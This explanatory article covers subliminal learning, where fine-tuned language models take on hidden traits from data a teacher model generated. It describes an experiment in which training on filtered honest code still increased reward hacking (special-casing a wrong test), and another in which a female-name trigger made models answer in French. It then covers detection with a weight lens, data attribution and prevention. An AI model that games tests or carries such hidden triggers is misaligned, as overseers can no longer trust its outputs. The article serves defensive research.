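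The model trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. In models trained with the default prompt, switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect. The student seems to attach the trait to words that appear in every training example.

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile for these reasons, but they could test only open models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers couldn't check whether the strong results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also depended on LoRA.

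Blank and colleagues separately found that full fine-tuning did not transfer traits in three open models. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found some with LoRA. Blank and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks did not need the special training conditions that language models seem to need.

Amjith and colleagues later found an exception to the claim about full fine-tuning. They used cat students as the text-reading part of an image generator and prompted it with "My favorite animal." Two fully fine-tuned students increased the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students on matched samples. In other tests, raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 barely reduced the extra probability that students gave to their trait when answering questions.

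This result covers only one animal and one prompt, and its measure is based on images, so it doesn't overturn the results for text. Amjith and colleagues also used a different model and ten times as many sequences as Nief and colleagues. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, because the best rate depends on the rank. A comparison at a single rate could make some settings look immune when they are only badly tuned.

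The strength of the effect clearly depends on the adapter. All of Dubiński and colleagues' student models used LoRA, and restricting the adapters to the model's attention layers raised the letter-counting score from 44.1% to 59.8%. Full fine-tuning is not reliable protection, however, and even an effect that occurred only with LoRA could do harm, since many commercial fine-tuning services use it.

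### Correct answers from a bad prompt

The meaning of the text can also pass on a trait when the filter checks only part of each example. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if that took special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time.

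The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and used a judge model to filter out the remaining hacks. They inspected the data themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the encouraging prompt still attached and another with it removed, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

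Hacking became less common after training with the original prompt but significantly more common than before after training without it, even though every example ended in an honest solution. A flawed filter is unlikely to explain the increase, because the researchers first saw it in a multiple-choice version of the task, where they needed no judge to identify the hack.

The examples also contained the model's reasoning, which showed more signs of test gaming than the code did. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and it noticed that a test expected 20 from the inputs 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to work around the test, then wrote the correct function. Such thoughts are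 a response to the encouraging prompt, but if that prompt is removed for training, the model learns to think about gaming tests even when nobody has suggested it. Its code may then follow from that reasoning.

To see how much of the effect was subliminal, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both hacked often before this training. But every model hacked more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it. Traces specific to GPT-4o-mini can't fully explain this difference, though they may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself, where it was strongest.

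Training on the code alone would settle whether the reasoning is responsible. If it is, most of the increase should vanish. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that this experiment would be valuable but had not run it. They report the result only for this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they don't think the mechanism explains why today's leading models hack. Still, Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem at Anthropic, where training on transcripts selected for good behaviour had little effect until the transcripts also contained good reasons for it.

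### Testing the trained model

Developers can't find a trait by auditing the kept items if no single item shows it, so they also have to test the trained model. The most informative comparison is with a control model trained in the same way on the same prompts, but with answers from a generator that lacks the suspected trait. All the experiments on number sequences relied on some comparison of this kind.

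Small effects take many answers to detect. If the control shows a behaviour in 2% of answers and the trained model in 4%, developers need about 1,100 answers from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They should test with the training prompt as well as the prompts they expect in use. For example, someone who tested Nief and colleagues' ChatGPT-prompted student only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves.

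Some traits appear only after a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' numbers. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts, so an evaluation without female names would have missed the trait. The triggered trait also transferred when a student learned from the written numbers without the teacher's probabilities, but this took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at only 17.0%.

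Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" looks for unknown traits in the model's weights instead of its answers. For each word w, they find the direction τ̂_w that represents it in the original model's activations, then measure how strongly the weight changes ΔW_m from training push the activations along it:

$$s(w)=\sum_m \left\lVert \hat{\tau}_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m \right\rVert^2$$

The word with the highest score is the best guess at the trait. Among 12,688 English words, the correct one ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When the candidates were limited to 30 animals or colours, the lens ranked the correct one first for 25 students, compared with at most 17 when the researchers used the probabilities of the students' answers. The lens also separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

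The method needs the original model for comparison, and it has worked so far on simple concepts learned through LoRA. It worked less well on students whose teachers hated something. Their highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "coward", and the hated thing never reached the top ten in the standard version. A complex trait, such as a tendency to cheat, would probably be even harder to find.

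### Finding the source

Once a test reveals a trait, developers may want to remove the examples that caused it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three methods that use gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. They tested preferences for three animals in each of three small open models. For a dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B, removing the sequences that the best method ranked highest brought the preference below its original level. The method worked less well for elephants in the same model, and none of the methods could reliably rank whole sequences in OLMo-3-7B.

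Removing individual tokens worked better, especially at positions where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But finding these positions requires other teachers to compare with, and the gradient methods require a known behaviour to trace, so neither is much use against a trait that nobody suspects.

Developers could also find the source of a trait by keeping records of where the data came from. For each item, they can store the model and version that wrote it, the base model behind that version, the full prompt, and the version of the filter that accepted it. If a generator later turns out to cheat, they can remove everything it wrote and retrain. They should keep the same records for labels and rewritten text, since Weckbecker and colleagues cite evidence that traits also pass through faithful paraphrases and through labels that only mark which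 of two answers is better.

There seems to be no experiment yet on how much such records help. The indirect case for them is that transfer depends on the base model and the prompts, and the finished text may reveal neither.

### Changing the generator or the prompts

Of the preventive measures, using a generator from another model family has the best evidence. Cloud and colleagues' result with GPT-4.1 and Qwen supports it, as does an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano on answers from the letter-counting teacher, which belongs to a different model family. Nemotron scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so the model was able to learn the task.

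Using a generator and a student from different model families blocks only the traces that depend on a shared base model. It would not have prevented the problem in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, where readable reasoning affected several models. It is also unavailable to developers who train a model on its own selected answers, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may amplify behaviour a model already has. A related version of the generator may not be different enough. Blank and colleagues found that the instruct and reasoning versions of OLMo-3-7B were similar enough that steering vectors from one helped predict the other's text.

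Developers can also change the prompts attached to the data. A comparison by Azarbal and colleagues supports the simplest rule, which is to keep a prompt that encourages bad behaviour attached to the answers it produced, or not to use those answers. In later work, Azarbal and others describe a deliberate reversal called recontextualization, in which the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and developers then train it on those answers under a more permissive prompt. The aim is to teach the model to behave well even when the prompt would allow misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they removed their extra instructions before training.

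Changing the prompt may hide a subliminal trait without removing it. In Nief and colleagues' work, a model's preference for wolves nearly vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt, but the weights had not changed, and the preference returned with the original prompt.
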